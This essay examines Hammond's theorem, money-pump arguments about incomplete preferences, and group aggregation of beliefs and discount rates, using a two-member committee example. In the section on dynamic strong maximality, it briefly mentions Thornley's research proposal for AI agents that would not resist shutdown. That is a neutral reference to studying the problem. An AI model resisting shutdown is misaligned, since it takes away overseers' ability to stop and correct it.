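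Completeness also fails, because Hammond defines preference by what an agent would accept from a pair, and no accurately labelled tree offers a choice between A-minus and A-minus*. Beckmann discusses Broome's example of Maurice, who prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, visiting Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to staying at home. Maurice explains that staying at home is cowardly when the alternative is mountaineering, so it is a different outcome from staying at home instead of visiting Rome. Nobody can offer him a choice between these two ways of staying at home, so his choices cannot reveal which he prefers.

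The theorem still applies to any set of consequences that can occur at the end of any path, whatever else the tree contains. Amounts of money may form such a set if the agent doesn't care how it got the money or what it turned down. An agent can protect almost any behaviour from the theorem by making the consequences more detailed. If each consequence included a complete history of the choices and chance events that led to it, trees with different histories would have no consequences in common, so there would be almost nothing to compare under the premises.

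Broome therefore lets us treat two outcomes as different only if it is rational to prefer one to the other. "The ticket after an even chance" passes this test if having had a chance is itself good for the members. The case for treating A-minus* as different from A-minus is harder to make, since both give the members 5 and 1. Hammond's own view in the paper on ethics is that only what is relevant to individuals matters. If the asterisk stands for regret that the members feel, that regret should lower their payoffs. For both members to prefer B, it would have to lower the first member's payoff of 5 by more than 3.

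## What rejecting a premise costs

A committee that rejects one of Hammond's premises can face four problems. It may end up with an outcome that every member likes less than another they could have had. It may give something up to avoid learning a fact or facing a later choice. It may have to plan far ahead and remember the options it has refused. It may also be unable to decide what to do at a node by looking only at what lies ahead.

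| Way out | Outcome that everyone likes less | Paying to avoid information or choices | What it must keep track of | Can judge a subtree alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apply the unanimity rule afresh at each square | possible | no | options still available | yes |
| Predict later choices and act cautiously | possible | possible | its own later choices | yes |
| Reject reduction and fold back the tree | possible | possible | its own later choices | yes |
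| Keep to a plan that was acceptable at the start | no | no | the whole plan and its own past | no |

The third row describes the committee with the concert ticket, which would pay to avoid having a choice after the coin toss. Only the last row avoids the first two drawbacks, so it matters a great deal whether a rational agent may let options it has refused affect its choices.

### A loss that the committee permits

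Gustafsson argues that rational preferences must be complete because an agent with incomplete preferences is open to a money pump. Gustafsson says such an argument counts against an agent only if the agent knows the whole sequence of offers in advance, since losing to someone with better information need not be irrational. The main premise is that it is irrational to knowingly pay for something one could have kept for free.

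The simplest version adds a trader to the committee's own tree. The committee owns A = (6,2), and the trader offers to swap it for B = (2,6), and then to swap B for A-minus = (5,1). The committee may accept both offers, which would leave each member 1 unit worse off.

Gustafsson calls a money pump *forcing* if rationality requires the agent to go along with it at every step. This one is non-forcing because the committee may stop at B, so the trader may end up swapping B for A without gaining anything.

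Jay, by contrast, has preferences among three jobs that form a loop. Jay has the very stimulating job and receives up to three offers, which stop once Jay accepts one. The first is to keep the job for a small fee, the second is to swap it for the fairly stimulating job, and the third is to swap it for the dull job. Jay would accept the third offer. Knowing this, Jay would accept the second, because Jay prefers the fairly stimulating job to the dull one. But Jay would rather pay the fee and keep the very stimulating job than have the fairly stimulating one, so Jay accepts the first offer and pays for a job Jay already had. Planning ahead makes Jay's loss certain, whereas the committee's loss is only possible.

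Some authors think a decision rule should not even permit a sure loss. Martin Peterson had raised a "weak money pump" against a rule for incomplete preferences, in which the rule allows such a loss without requiring it. In *Ensemble Prospectism*, Kaivanto (2016) revises the rule to make it immune to this objection. The revised rule takes account of every coherent way to complete the agent's preferences. In *Small amendment arguments*, van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens (2025) are less worried about incomplete preferences themselves. They generalise the small-improvement argument and conclude that it need not reveal any problem for rational choice. That fits the committee, which always has an acceptable option at a single square and gets into trouble only over a sequence of choices.

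### Why Gustafsson blames the first move

Gustafsson does not leave the matter at a permitted loss. The next part of the argument aims to show that the committee should never have passed up A:

1. Passing up A and then taking A-minus is an irrational sequence of choices.
2. If an agent's beliefs and preferences are not irrational but its sequence of choices is, at least one of those choices is irrational.
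3. Taking A-minus at the second square is not irrational, because the committee does not prefer B and nothing else is available.
4. Passing up A is therefore irrational if the committee goes on to take A-minus.
5. Whether a choice is rational cannot depend on what the agent will in fact do later. Passing up A is therefore irrational even if the committee goes on to take B.

Step 3 relies on *decision-tree separability*, the principle that which choices are rational at a node depends only on the part of the tree still ahead. It resembles Hammond's premise of subtree consistency, but concerns what is rational rather than how the agent behaves. Gustafsson supports step 4 by asking which choice the committee would regret. If it ends up with A-minus, it has a reason to regret turning down A, but not B, which it did not prefer.

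Under the resulting rule of precaution, an agent should not pass up option A if doing so leads to a choice between a worse version of A and an option B that it does not prefer to that worse version.

For a committee, this rule is hard to accept. Suppose the committee is 99% likely to take B at the second square. Moving on is then worth (2.03, 5.95), nearly 4 units more to the second member than A. The rule still requires the committee to take A, so it settles the disagreement in the first member's favour, although the unanimity rule leaves it open. Gustafsson accepts this even when the agent is certain that it will choose B. The argument does not depend on how likely the agent thinks it is to choose B, and a habit of settling gaps in one direction does not make it irrational to settle them in the other. But a committee with a reliable habit will not suffer the loss that the precaution is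 supposed to prevent.

Step 2 can also be disputed. Gustafsson discusses a counterexample from Rabinowicz that describes an undecided agent by two rankings, much like those of the committee's two members. The second member's ranking supports passing up A in the hope of B, and the first member's supports taking A-minus over B, but neither ranking places A-minus above A. Rabinowicz concludes that the sequence of choices can be irrational even if neither choice is.

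Gustafsson replies that a ban on the sequence alone would never guide the agent, because it would not rule out a particular choice at any moment. If the ban did rule out A-minus at the second square, that choice would be irrational, and we would be rejecting step 3 instead. So a committee that wants a rule to guide it away from A-minus after it has passed up A has to give up separability.

### A loss that caution makes certain

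Precaution keeps the committee from ending up with A-minus in the simple tree, but it doesn't help in the holiday puzzle, because whichever box gets the $50, the committee can leave the money behind at the next choice. Gustafsson, citing Hammond, uses a tree of the same shape as the holiday puzzle.

In a longer tree, caution itself causes the loss. Let A-minus-minus be (4,0) and B-minus be (1,5). The committee owns A and receives up to four offers, which stop as soon as it accepts one.

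| Square | Offer | If it refuses | What a cautious committee does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A-minus (5,1) | goes to square 2 | accepts |
| 2 | A-minus-minus (4,0) | goes to square 3 | may accept or refuse |
| 3 | B (2,6) | goes to square 4 | accepts |
| 4 | B-minus (1,5) | keeps A (6,2) | may accept or refuse |

We can check the last column by working backwards. At square 4 the members disagree about A and B-minus, so the committee may choose either. Refusing B at square 3 therefore risks B-minus, which both members like less than B, and can't lead to anything both like better. A cautious committee accepts B. At square 2 it is therefore choosing, in effect, between A-minus-minus and B, and may take either. Refusing A-minus at square 1 risks A-minus-minus and can't lead to anything both members like better than A-minus. The committee therefore accepts A-minus, even though refusing every offer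 would have left it with A.

*On The Independence Axiom*, an essay defending agents who violate independence, argues that sophisticated choosers are immune to money pumps because they never form a plan that they will later abandon. The cautious committee shows that following through on a plan is not enough. It plans to accept the first offer and does so, yet it pays for what it could have kept.

This pump is forcing only for an agent that follows the rule of precaution. Someone who thinks permitting a loss is harmless will reject step 1, and then has no argument for the rule. A committee that keeps to an initially acceptable plan also avoids the pump. Only A and B are acceptable at the start, so it refuses the first two offers, then either takes B or keeps A.

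The argument for completeness also assumes that a gap remains when either option is made slightly worse. This holds for the committee's gap between A and B, because its members still disagree if we subtract 1 from both their payoffs for either option. Another premise is that a combination of preferences is irrational in every situation if it would force an agent to be irrational in one possible situation. Given this premise, the committee cannot reply that no trader will ever make it these four offers. Hammond's unrestricted domain has much the same effect, since both assumptions make unlikely trees relevant.

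In *There are no coherence theorems*, Thornley stresses that money-pump arguments need substantive assumptions, so their conclusions are not theorems. Thornley also considers one of the assumptions behind the case for completeness likely false. Hammond's result is a theorem, but drawing a conclusion about rationality from it requires defending its premises. Gustafsson's argument cannot defend subtree consistency, because it assumes separability from the start. It does present a dilemma for agents that accept separability and have preference gaps. They must either permit losses they could have avoided or, if they take precautions against them, accept a sure loss in some other tree.

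### Refusing free information

An agent that maximises expected utility never has a reason to refuse free information, because it can always ignore what it learns. Let pₛ be the probability of state s, and u(a,s) the utility of act a in that state. Then

$$\max_a\sum_s p_s\,u(a,s)\;\le\;\sum_s p_s\max_a u(a,s)$$

The left side is the value of choosing an act first, and the right side is the value of learning the state first.

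This guarantee can fail for someone who violates independence. Suppose a person with common-ratio preferences has a 25% chance of winning a draw. The winner gets a choice of $3,000 for certain or an 80% chance of $4,000. The person can choose now or after hearing the result of the draw. To encourage people to hear the result first, the organiser adds $10 to any prize they then win.

To put numbers on this, suppose the person values a chance p of x dollars at w(p) times x, where

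$$w(1)=1,\quad w(0.8)=0.7,\quad w(0.25)=0.3,\quad w(0.2)=0.27$$

| Plan | Overall lottery | Value at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the sure amount now | 25% chance of $3,000 | 900 |
| Choose the gamble now | 20% chance of $4,000 | 1,080 |
| Listen, then take the sure amount | 25% chance of $3,010 | 903 |
| Listen, then gamble | 20% chance of $4,010 | 1,082.70 |

Listening and then gambling is the best plan. But after winning the draw, the person would value the sure $3,010 at 3,010 and the gamble at only 0.7 × 4,010 = 2,807. A sophisticated chooser predicts that they would take the sure amount, so listening is worth only 903 to them. They therefore refuse the information and the extra $10, and choose the gamble now. This leaves them with a 20% chance of $4,000 instead of a 20% chance of $4,010.

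Jaffray counts paying to avoid information as a clear case of choosing a dominated plan, because information received before a decision only adds to the plans available. A resolute chooser would listen to the news, then gamble, and win the extra $10 if the gamble succeeded. The sophisticated chooser can answer that listening and then gambling was not a real option for someone with their preferences. This explains why they avoid the information, but they have still chosen a dominated plan.

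Preference gaps can have the same effect, even though the committee satisfies independence. In the coin-toss tree, the committee chooses between A and the compromise D = (3,3) after heads, and between B and D after tails. Suppose it settles each gap by tossing another fair coin. If it waits to decide, it can expect (4.5,2.5) after heads and (2.5,4.5) after tails, which average (3.5,3.5). If it commits in advance to A after heads and B after tails, the plan is worth (4,4). Each member would therefore give up almost half a unit for the committee to decide before learning the result of the first toss.

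The inequality does not apply to this committee, because its later choices do not maximise any single utility function. The news cannot make a committee worse off if it adopts the (4,4) plan and keeps to it.

### Planning and memory

Keeping to a plan has its own costs. Jaffray points out that comparing all the plans in a tree may be impractical even for a problem of medium size. Suppose a problem has several rounds, each with a coin toss followed by a choice between two moves. If we count only the moves a plan specifies at squares it can reach, the number of plans Rₙ for n rounds is

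$$R_n=(2R_{n-1})^2,\qquad R_0=1$$

This gives 4 plans for one round, 64 for two, 16,384 for three and more than a billion for four. The four-round tree has only 170 squares, so an agent that can judge each subtree separately can solve it with 170 comparisons, one at each square.

The committee can find one acceptable plan without comparing every plan. It puts weights on its members and works backwards, as in Jaffray's procedure for cooperation between selves. This saves a lot of calculation, but the committee must use the same weights throughout.

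The committee also needs to remember which options it has turned down. Thornley suggests that it never settle on an option it likes less than one it has already turned down. Under this policy, it would refuse A-minus after passing up A. But it cannot keep the record forever. If it had turned down A on one occasion and B on another, and later had to choose between A-minus and B-minus, the policy would rule out both. So it also has to decide which past choices belong to the present problem.

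A decision is harder to hand over when a subtree can't be judged alone. A manager might take over two partners' business halfway through a negotiation, with two offers on the table. If the partners apply the unanimity rule afresh, the manager needs to know only the offers and the partners' preferences. But if they keep to earlier plans, the manager must also find out what they have already refused.

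*Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* objects that separability tacitly assumes agents have no memory. This slightly overstates the assumption. Gustafsson's agent may remember everything, but its memory of refused options must not affect which remaining options are rational to choose. In Gustafsson's view, the lost chance of A is a sunk cost by the time the committee reaches the second square.

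*Money Pump with Foresight* (2000) takes a position between these two. It accepts that nobody can exploit a resolute chooser, but denies that rationality requires resoluteness, because it assesses actions locally. On this view, as on Hedden's, keeping to a plan may be a useful policy, but a committee can take A-minus without acting irrationally, which is the possibility Gustafsson wanted to exclude.

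### Would the members sign away their vetoes?

A committee might fill the gaps in its preferences instead of planning around them. In *Why Subagents?*, Wentworth argued, with a financial market as his main example, that a group of utility maximisers can leave some pairs of options unranked without being exploitable. He withdrew this conclusion in *Why Not Subagents?*, written with Lorell, which argues that such a group has an incentive to complete its preferences by contract.

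Their example is two people who share a pizza and change the topping only when both agree. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. One ranks anchovy above both, and the other ranks it below both. If they have mushroom, one vetoes a change to anchovy, and if they have anchovy, the other vetoes a change to pepperoni. They could agree in advance to each give up one of these vetoes. The pair would then rank pepperoni above anchovy and anchovy above mushroom.

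The same deal works for the committee, with A-minus in place of mushroom, A in place of pepperoni and B in place of anchovy. Suppose the committee is equally likely to hold A-minus and be offered B, or to hold B and be offered A. If the members use their vetoes, the committee keeps what it has, which is worth (3.5,3.5) on average. If they give up their vetoes, it ends up with B half the time and A half the time, which is worth (4,4) on average.

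The terms depend on how often each offer arrives. Suppose the committee holds A-minus only a quarter of the time:

| Agreement | A-minus | A | B | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both members keep their vetoes | 1/4 | 0 | 3/4 | (2.75, 4.75) |
| Both give up their vetoes | 0 | 3/4 | 1/4 | (5, 3) |
| The second member gives up the veto with probability 1/3 | 0 | 1/4 | 3/4 | (3, 5) |

The second member would reject the agreement in the middle row. In the last row, the first member always lets the committee trade A-minus for B, and the second lets it trade B for A only a third of the time. The committee ends up with B as often as before, so the only change is that A replaces A-minus, and both members gain.

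*Why Not Subagents?* generalises this. If one option is better than another and a third is unranked against both, a random contract of this kind can shift probability from the worse option to the better one. If there is no such trio, the preferences already fit a utility function that treats unranked pairs as ties. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that when members can sign contracts, only preferences without such a trio are stable.

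They also acknowledge some weak points. The members look ahead when they sign the contract but not when they trade, and members who expect different offers may not find terms that suit them both. Contracts can also be expensive. Private information can prevent deals that would benefit both sides, as Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved for bargaining between a buyer and a seller.

Thornley replied that the example depends on a short-sighted veto rule. Suppose the committee holds A-minus and knows it can trade A-minus for B and then B for A. Under the veto rule, the first member blocks the first trade. A committee that compares whole sequences of trades makes both trades, since both members prefer A to A-minus, and its preferences can stay incomplete. If the committee doesn't know about the second trade, it may fail to get A, but a loss it is unaware of gives it no reason to change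 its preferences. A far-sighted designer might complete the preferences of a short-sighted agent, but Thornley argued that this would not show that the agent itself was under any pressure to complete them.

Wentworth objected that an agent that looks ahead may still not know which offers will arrive. Thornley answered by assigning probabilities to uncertain offers. If there is a 50% chance that an offer of A will follow, trading A-minus for B gives an even lottery between A and B, worth (4,4). The members disagree about whether the lottery is better than A-minus, so the committee may accept or refuse the trade.

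This answers the objection for a committee that already holds A-minus. But the committee could choose its policy before it knows what it will hold. In the case with equal chances, using both vetoes is worth (3.5,3.5) and giving up both is worth (4,4). A committee that compares whole plans will therefore rule out using both vetoes. It gets the benefit of the contract without signing one, and may then behave just as it would have under the contract.

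### Acting as if preferences were complete

Wentworth made a similar objection to Petersen's rule, dynamic strong maximality (DSM). A DSM agent first picks one of several permissible plans, then acts as if it had complete preferences favouring that plan. In Wentworth's view, the rule therefore completes the agent's preferences all at once. This mattered to Wentworth because Thornley's proposal for AI agents that would not resist being shut down depends on how the agents behave.

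Petersen answered that the agent's choice of a plan does not reveal a preference for it. Suppose the committee can choose from A, A-minus and B, and picks B. If it faces the same menu again, it may pick A, which would be a mistake if it had come to prefer B. Petersen calls it *trammelling* when repeated choices shrink the set of permissible options, and argues that DSM does not cause this when the agent knows what the tree contains. A and B were both permissible before the committee picked B, and both remain permissible whenever it faces the menu as a new problem.

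Which of them is right about the committee's behaviour depends on how much a single plan covers. Suppose the committee makes one plan for its whole life, knows the probability of every offer, and can use coin tosses to choose between plans. Every acceptable plan then maximises a weighted total of the members' utilities, for some weights. This total is a probability-weighted sum over the branches at each chance node, so the plan must also maximise it on every branch the committee might reach. From then on, the committee chooses as a single agent maximising that total could. Wentworth's description fits this case, although the committee's preferences did not determine the weights.

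A committee that makes a separate plan for each problem can behave differently. It might pick B over A on Monday and A-minus over B on Tuesday. Both choices are acceptable, but no ordering that places A above A-minus allows both, so the gaps in the committee's preferences remain in its behaviour as well as in its judgements.

The committee's choices also leave both members worse off if each member's payoffs add up across the two days. Choosing B on Monday and A-minus on Tuesday gives a total of (7,7), while choosing A on Monday and B on Tuesday would have given (8,8). DSM cannot prevent this loss if the committee treats the two days as separate problems. If the committee treats them as one problem, DSM rules out choosing B and then A-minus, but the options it may choose on Tuesday then depend on what it chose on Monday.

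## What accepting the theorem costs a committee

A committee that ranks every option on one fixed scale would never choose B over A on Monday and then A-minus over B on Tuesday. It can keep all of Hammond's premises and avoid the losses that come from incomplete preferences. But its members disagree about how B compares with A, so it needs a way to decide where each option belongs on the scale.

### Why a society should have an ordering

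In his paper on ethics, Hammond explains why a society should not simply follow the Pareto rule. Social decisions come in stages, and any rule that covers every decision tree and meets the other premises reveals an ordering. A society whose preferences have gaps like the committee's must therefore violate one of these premises.

Hammond adds that the main alternatives to expected utility put a society at risk of abandoning its plans when nothing unforeseen has happened. This is a weak objection to the unanimity rule, because the committee never prefers another continuation to the one it planned. In *Consequentialism and Bayesian Rationality in Normal Form Games*, Hammond also concedes that these arguments do not really justify expected-utility maximisation, and only indicate that critics should explain how to make a series of decisions in a tree. A committee that keeps to an initially acceptable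 plan has such an explanation, so Hammond's answer should persuade the committee only if it accepts subtree consistency.

Some moral theorists object that ethics is too subtle to reduce to maximising a ranking. Hammond compares ethics with chess, where each player has an optimal strategy but the game is too complicated for anyone to find it. Ranking outcomes is also a simple idea, but the outcomes can be immensely complicated.

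### From separate lotteries to a weighted sum

The premises alone do not require a society's ranking to reflect its members' interests. A committee that always chose the option with the lowest total would satisfy the premises, even though it would choose A-minus over A. Hammond therefore adds two assumptions about individuals.

Hammond treats a social consequence as a list of personal consequences, one for each member, containing everything ethically relevant to that member. Under *individualistic consequentialism*, only each person's own lottery matters, however the lotteries are correlated. Suppose one coin toss gives both members a prize or neither, and another gives the prize to exactly one of them. Each member has an even chance of winning under either toss, so Hammond treats the tosses as equivalent.

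*Individual welfarism* is the principle that when a decision affects only one person, society should do what is right for that person, whatever fixed lotteries everyone else faces. The premises and continuity imply that each person has a welfare function whose expected value society should maximise in such decisions.

Take two social lotteries, (p₁, p₂) and (q₁, q₂), where p₁ and q₁ are equally good for the first member and p₂ and q₂ are equally good for the second. Replacing q₁ with p₁ affects only the first member, so society is indifferent between (q₁, q₂) and (p₁, q₂). Replacing q₂ with p₂ then affects only the second, so society is indifferent between (p₁, q₂) and (p₁, p₂). It must therefore be indifferent between the original two lotteries.

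This gives *Pareto indifference*, the principle that society is indifferent whenever every member is. John Harsanyi had assumed this principle in 1955 and proved that a society that also maximises expected utility must maximise a weighted sum of its members' utilities. Under Pareto indifference, society's score for a lottery depends only on the members' expected utilities, so we can write it as f(x), where x lists those utilities. Mixing two lotteries averages each member's utility, and an expected-utility maximiser must average its own scores in the same way:

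$$f(\alpha x+(1-\alpha)y)=\alpha f(x)+(1-\alpha)f(y)$$

A function with this property is a constant plus a weighted sum:

$$f(x)=c+w_1x_1+w_2x_2$$

Individual welfarism makes both weights positive. Because the sum gives no credit for a fair coin toss, Diamond's objection applies here too.

Hammond's derivation requires decision trees in which the choice affects one person's consequences and leaves everyone else's unchanged. Two partners who must sign with the same supplier never face such a tree. Hammond accepts that these choices may be impossible in practice but finds it helpful to imagine them. The partners can avoid relying on imagined choices by adopting Pareto indifference directly, as Harsanyi did.

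Hammond's welfare numbers also differ from the utilities in the committee's table. Each person's welfare number represents what society ought to do when only that person is affected, and it reflects their tastes only as far as those tastes ethically should count. The sum might therefore leave out a partner's enjoyment of taking risks.

### How the weights rank A, A-minus and B

Suppose the committee uses its members' own utilities, with weight w on the first member and 1 − w on the second. The scores are

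$$A:\;2+4w\qquad A^-:\;1+4w\qquad B:\;6-4w$$

A always scores one more than A-minus, so the committee never ends up with A-minus when A was available. In general, any weight strictly between 0 and 1 rules out an option if another is at least as good for both members and better for one. At 0 or 1, the committee ignores one member and might accept an option that is worse for that member and no better for the other.

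A and B have the same score when w = 1/2, and A-minus and B when w = 5/8. In the tree that offers A first and then A-minus or B, the weighted committee chooses as follows:

| Weight on the first member | Ranking | First square | Second square |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1/2 | B, A, A-minus | move on | B |
| Exactly 1/2 | A and B tie, then A-minus | A or move on | B |
| Between 1/2 and 5/8 | A, B, A-minus | A | B |
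| Exactly 5/8 | A, then A-minus and B tie | A | A-minus or B |
| Above 5/8 | A, A-minus, B | A | A-minus |

The unanimity rule accepts both A and B from the full menu, but the weighted committee does so only at a weight of exactly 1/2. Even then, if A improves slightly to (6.1, 2.1), the committee must choose it over B, although the second member still prefers B by almost 4 units.

Equal weights are meaningful only if the members' units of utility are comparable. Doubling all the first member's utilities leaves that member's preferences unchanged but changes A's utilities to (12,2) and B's to (4,6). A then wins under equal weights, and the tie between A and B moves to w = 1/3.

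Hammond's premises do not determine w. The paper on ethics calls the formal structure an "empty shell" that still needs substantive ethical judgements. To compare A with B, the committee must decide a question that the unanimity rule left open, which is whether the first member's gain of 4 from having A instead of B outweighs the second member's loss of 4.

### Members who disagree about the facts

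Harsanyi's theorem assumes that everyone uses the same probabilities. Suppose the first member puts the chance that demand will rise at 3/4 and the second puts it at 1/4. Under one plan the committee takes A if demand rises and B otherwise, and under the other it does the reverse. Each member thinks the first plan has a 3/4 chance of giving them their favourite, so both value it at 5 and the other plan at 3.

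Now suppose the committee maximises expected utility with a single probability p that demand will rise and a weight w on the first member. The first plan's advantage over the second is

$$(2p-1)(8w-4)$$

This is positive only if p and w are both above 1/2 or both below it. The committee must therefore lean towards the same member on both facts and values. If it takes the midpoint between them on either, it is indifferent between two plans that both members rank the same way.

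Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979), in *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making*, considered procedures that derive a group's beliefs only from its members' beliefs and its values only from their values. If the belief procedure respects unanimity and the group never chooses something that is worse for everyone, the group must adopt one member's beliefs. Mongin (1993), in *Consistent Bayesian Aggregation*, dropped the requirement that the group form its beliefs and values separately. Under technical conditions about how the members differ, the group must still take its probabilities or its utilities from one member. Under a stronger unanimity condition, where one member's strict preference decides the matter if nobody objects, no solution exists unless the members have the same probabilities or the same utilities.

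A committee can avoid the problem by having each member calculate expected utilities with their own probabilities, then adding these up. If the members start with equal weights, the first then counts three times as much as the second if demand rises, and a third as much if it does not. The committee chooses A after a rise and B otherwise, as both members wanted.

This method respects unanimity and satisfies Hammond's three premises, but it violates state independence, the further assumption that separates beliefs from desires. Mongin's theorem excludes it because the theorem assumes that a group's utilities do not depend on the state of the world. The method also reduces the influence of members who gave a lower probability to the event that occurred, so they have less say in what the committee does next.

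Perhaps the committee should not always respect such agreement. Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, describes a poor country whose people all want a bridge to a richer neighbour. Some want it because they expect it to end their traditional way of life. The others want to keep that way of life and expect the bridge to leave it intact. Mongin argues that this agreement gives an outsider no reason to build the bridge, because the two groups' reasons conflict.

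One response is to require a group to follow its members only when they agree about both probabilities and utilities. In 2004, Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler proved that a modified unanimity condition lets a group average its members' beliefs and, separately, their utilities. The committee above could then set both p and w to 1/2 and be indifferent between the two plans.

But averaging beliefs can also go wrong. Mongin imagines two people who each draw a ball from an urn, replace it, and see only their own draw. A tenth of the balls are white. Someone who has drawn a white ball thinks there is a 10% chance that the number of white balls drawn is even, since the other person would have to have drawn one too. If both report 10%, an observer can infer that both drew white and the number is certainly even, yet the average of their reports is still 10%. The problem disappears if the two compare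 their answers before reporting, so committee members should share what they know before averaging their beliefs.

### Members who discount the future differently

Agreement about the facts does not help if some members are more patient than others. In *Collective Dynamic Choice*, Jackson and Yariv (2011) imagine a household of two, Constantine and Patience. Each day of delay multiplies the value of a benefit by 0.5 for Constantine and by 0.8 for Patience. The household adds up their values with equal weights.

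| Choice | Total for 10 units on the earlier day | Total for 15 units on the later day |
|---|---|---|
| Today or tomorrow | 20 | 19.5 |
| Tomorrow or the day after | 13 | 13.35 |

The household plans to wait for the 15 units when both benefits are in the future, but takes the 10 units once they are available immediately. Neither person would change their mind if they were choosing alone, since Constantine always prefers the 10 units and Patience always prefers the 15.

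This kind of reversal can lead to the worst available outcome. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, describes an agent that adds up the value of work and play but discounts play more steeply. Playing forever is worth 1, working forever is worth 3, and playing today and then working forever is worth 3.2. The agent plays today and plans to start work tomorrow, but it faces the same choice every day, so it plays forever.

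Jackson and Yariv prove that the difficulty extends beyond weighted sums. In their theorem, each member discounts a shared stream of consumption by a constant factor per period, and the factors differ. The group ranks streams by a smooth utility function that respects unanimity. Its ranking is also *time-consistent*, which here means that delaying two streams equally, or changing a part they have in common, never reverses their order. Under these conditions, the group must use one member's discount factor. If no two members have the same factor, that member is a dictator.

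A three-period example shows why a compromise fails. A member's discount factor is how much that member values a unit next period relative to a unit now.

| Stream | Value with factor 0 | Value with factor 1/2 | Value with factor 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 10, 10 | 10 | 17.5 | 30 |
| 11, 4, 16 | 11 | 17 | 31 |
| 12, 4, 13 | 12 | 17.25 | 29 |

Suppose a group has two members, with discount factors 0 and 1, and adopts the average, 1/2. Both members prefer the stream 11, 4, 16 to the stream 10, 10, 10, but the group prefers 10, 10, 10.

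Voting does not solve the problem either, because majority preferences can form a loop even when the group can compare every pair. If the group also has a member whose factor is 1/2, a majority prefers 11, 4, 16 to the steady stream, and a majority prefers 12, 4, 13 to 11, 4, 16. But a majority also prefers the steady stream to 12, 4, 13.

The theorem requires more than two periods and a wide enough range of options. According to *Monotone additive statistics* (2021), a group that compares only single rewards on known dates can use any discount rate between its members' lowest and highest. If the dates are uncertain, a group that maximises expected discounted utility and respects unanimity must again have a dictator.

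### Choosing for others in the laboratory

Jackson and Yariv (2014), in *Present Bias and Collective Dynamic Choice in the Lab*, report an experiment on how people combine different discount rates. The 60 subjects, in six sessions, each made 38 choices between sets of payments to a group of three. Each subject's choices determined what other people earned.

The experiment used coloured tokens to stand for payments in different periods, so nobody had to wait for money. Each member's discount factor determined how much the tokens paid. A blue token was worth one cent to everyone, but a red token, which stood for the next period, was worth 0.2 cents to one member and 0.9 to another. The subjects usually saw only the resulting payments. In separate sessions, subjects who saw the tokens and discount factors made choices that were statistically indistinguishable from those of the other subjects.

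In one pair of problems, the third member got 80 cents whatever the subject chose. The other two members' payments were:

| Problem | Earlier option | Later option |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 105 and 105 | 32 and 144 |
| Both options delayed by one period | 21 and 95 | 6 and 130 |

More than a third of the subjects chose the earlier option in the original problem and the later one after the delay. Across the problems that tested for time consistency, 75% of subjects were present-biased, meaning they became more patient when both options moved into the future. Only one of the 60 was time-consistent. Just under a third chose as if they cared only about total payments, while the rest also gave some weight to equality.

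The experiment is evidence that people who try to be fair to several others use the kind of sum that produces reversals. Simply adding up the payments favours the earlier option in the original problem, by 210 to 176, and the later option after the delay, by 136 to 116. The results are weaker evidence of impatience or weakness of will, because the subjects had no plan to abandon.

### Weights that change over time

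Millner and Heal (2018), in *Time consistency and time invariance in collective intertemporal choice*, argue that Jackson and Yariv's definition of time consistency combines two requirements. One is that delaying two streams equally leaves their ranking unchanged. The other, *time invariance*, is that the group judges future streams in the same way on every date. A group can carry out its plans without a dictator if it gives up time invariance and lets its members' weights change. After t days, member i's weight must be proportional to

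$$w_i\,\delta_i^{\,t}$$

where wᵢ is the member's initial weight and δᵢ the discount factor.

If Constantine and Patience start with equal weights, their weights are about 38% and 62% after one day. Taking the 10 units is then worth 10 and waiting for the 15 is worth about 10.3, so the household waits as planned. Pitis proposes a similar solution for artificial agents that serve several people, making the reward for an action depend on what happened earlier.

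*On the time consistency of collective preferences* (2016) also objects to the assumption of constant weights. It adds that Jackson and Yariv treat the shared stream as given, which leaves out ways of resolving the conflict, such as compensating the more patient members.

Differences in patience do not prevent a committee from satisfying Hammond's premises. If each consequence is a complete dated stream, the committee can rank all the streams once, using its initial weights, and follow that ranking at every node. The weights change over time only because the committee applies the same ranking at later dates. A committee that resets to equal weights every morning violates Hammond's consequentialism, as the naive drug-taker does.

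But under a fixed ranking, the most patient member gradually gains control. After ten days, Constantine has less than 1% of the weight. If Constantine and Patience formed a new household that day, with the same tastes and options, they would again count equally and might choose differently.
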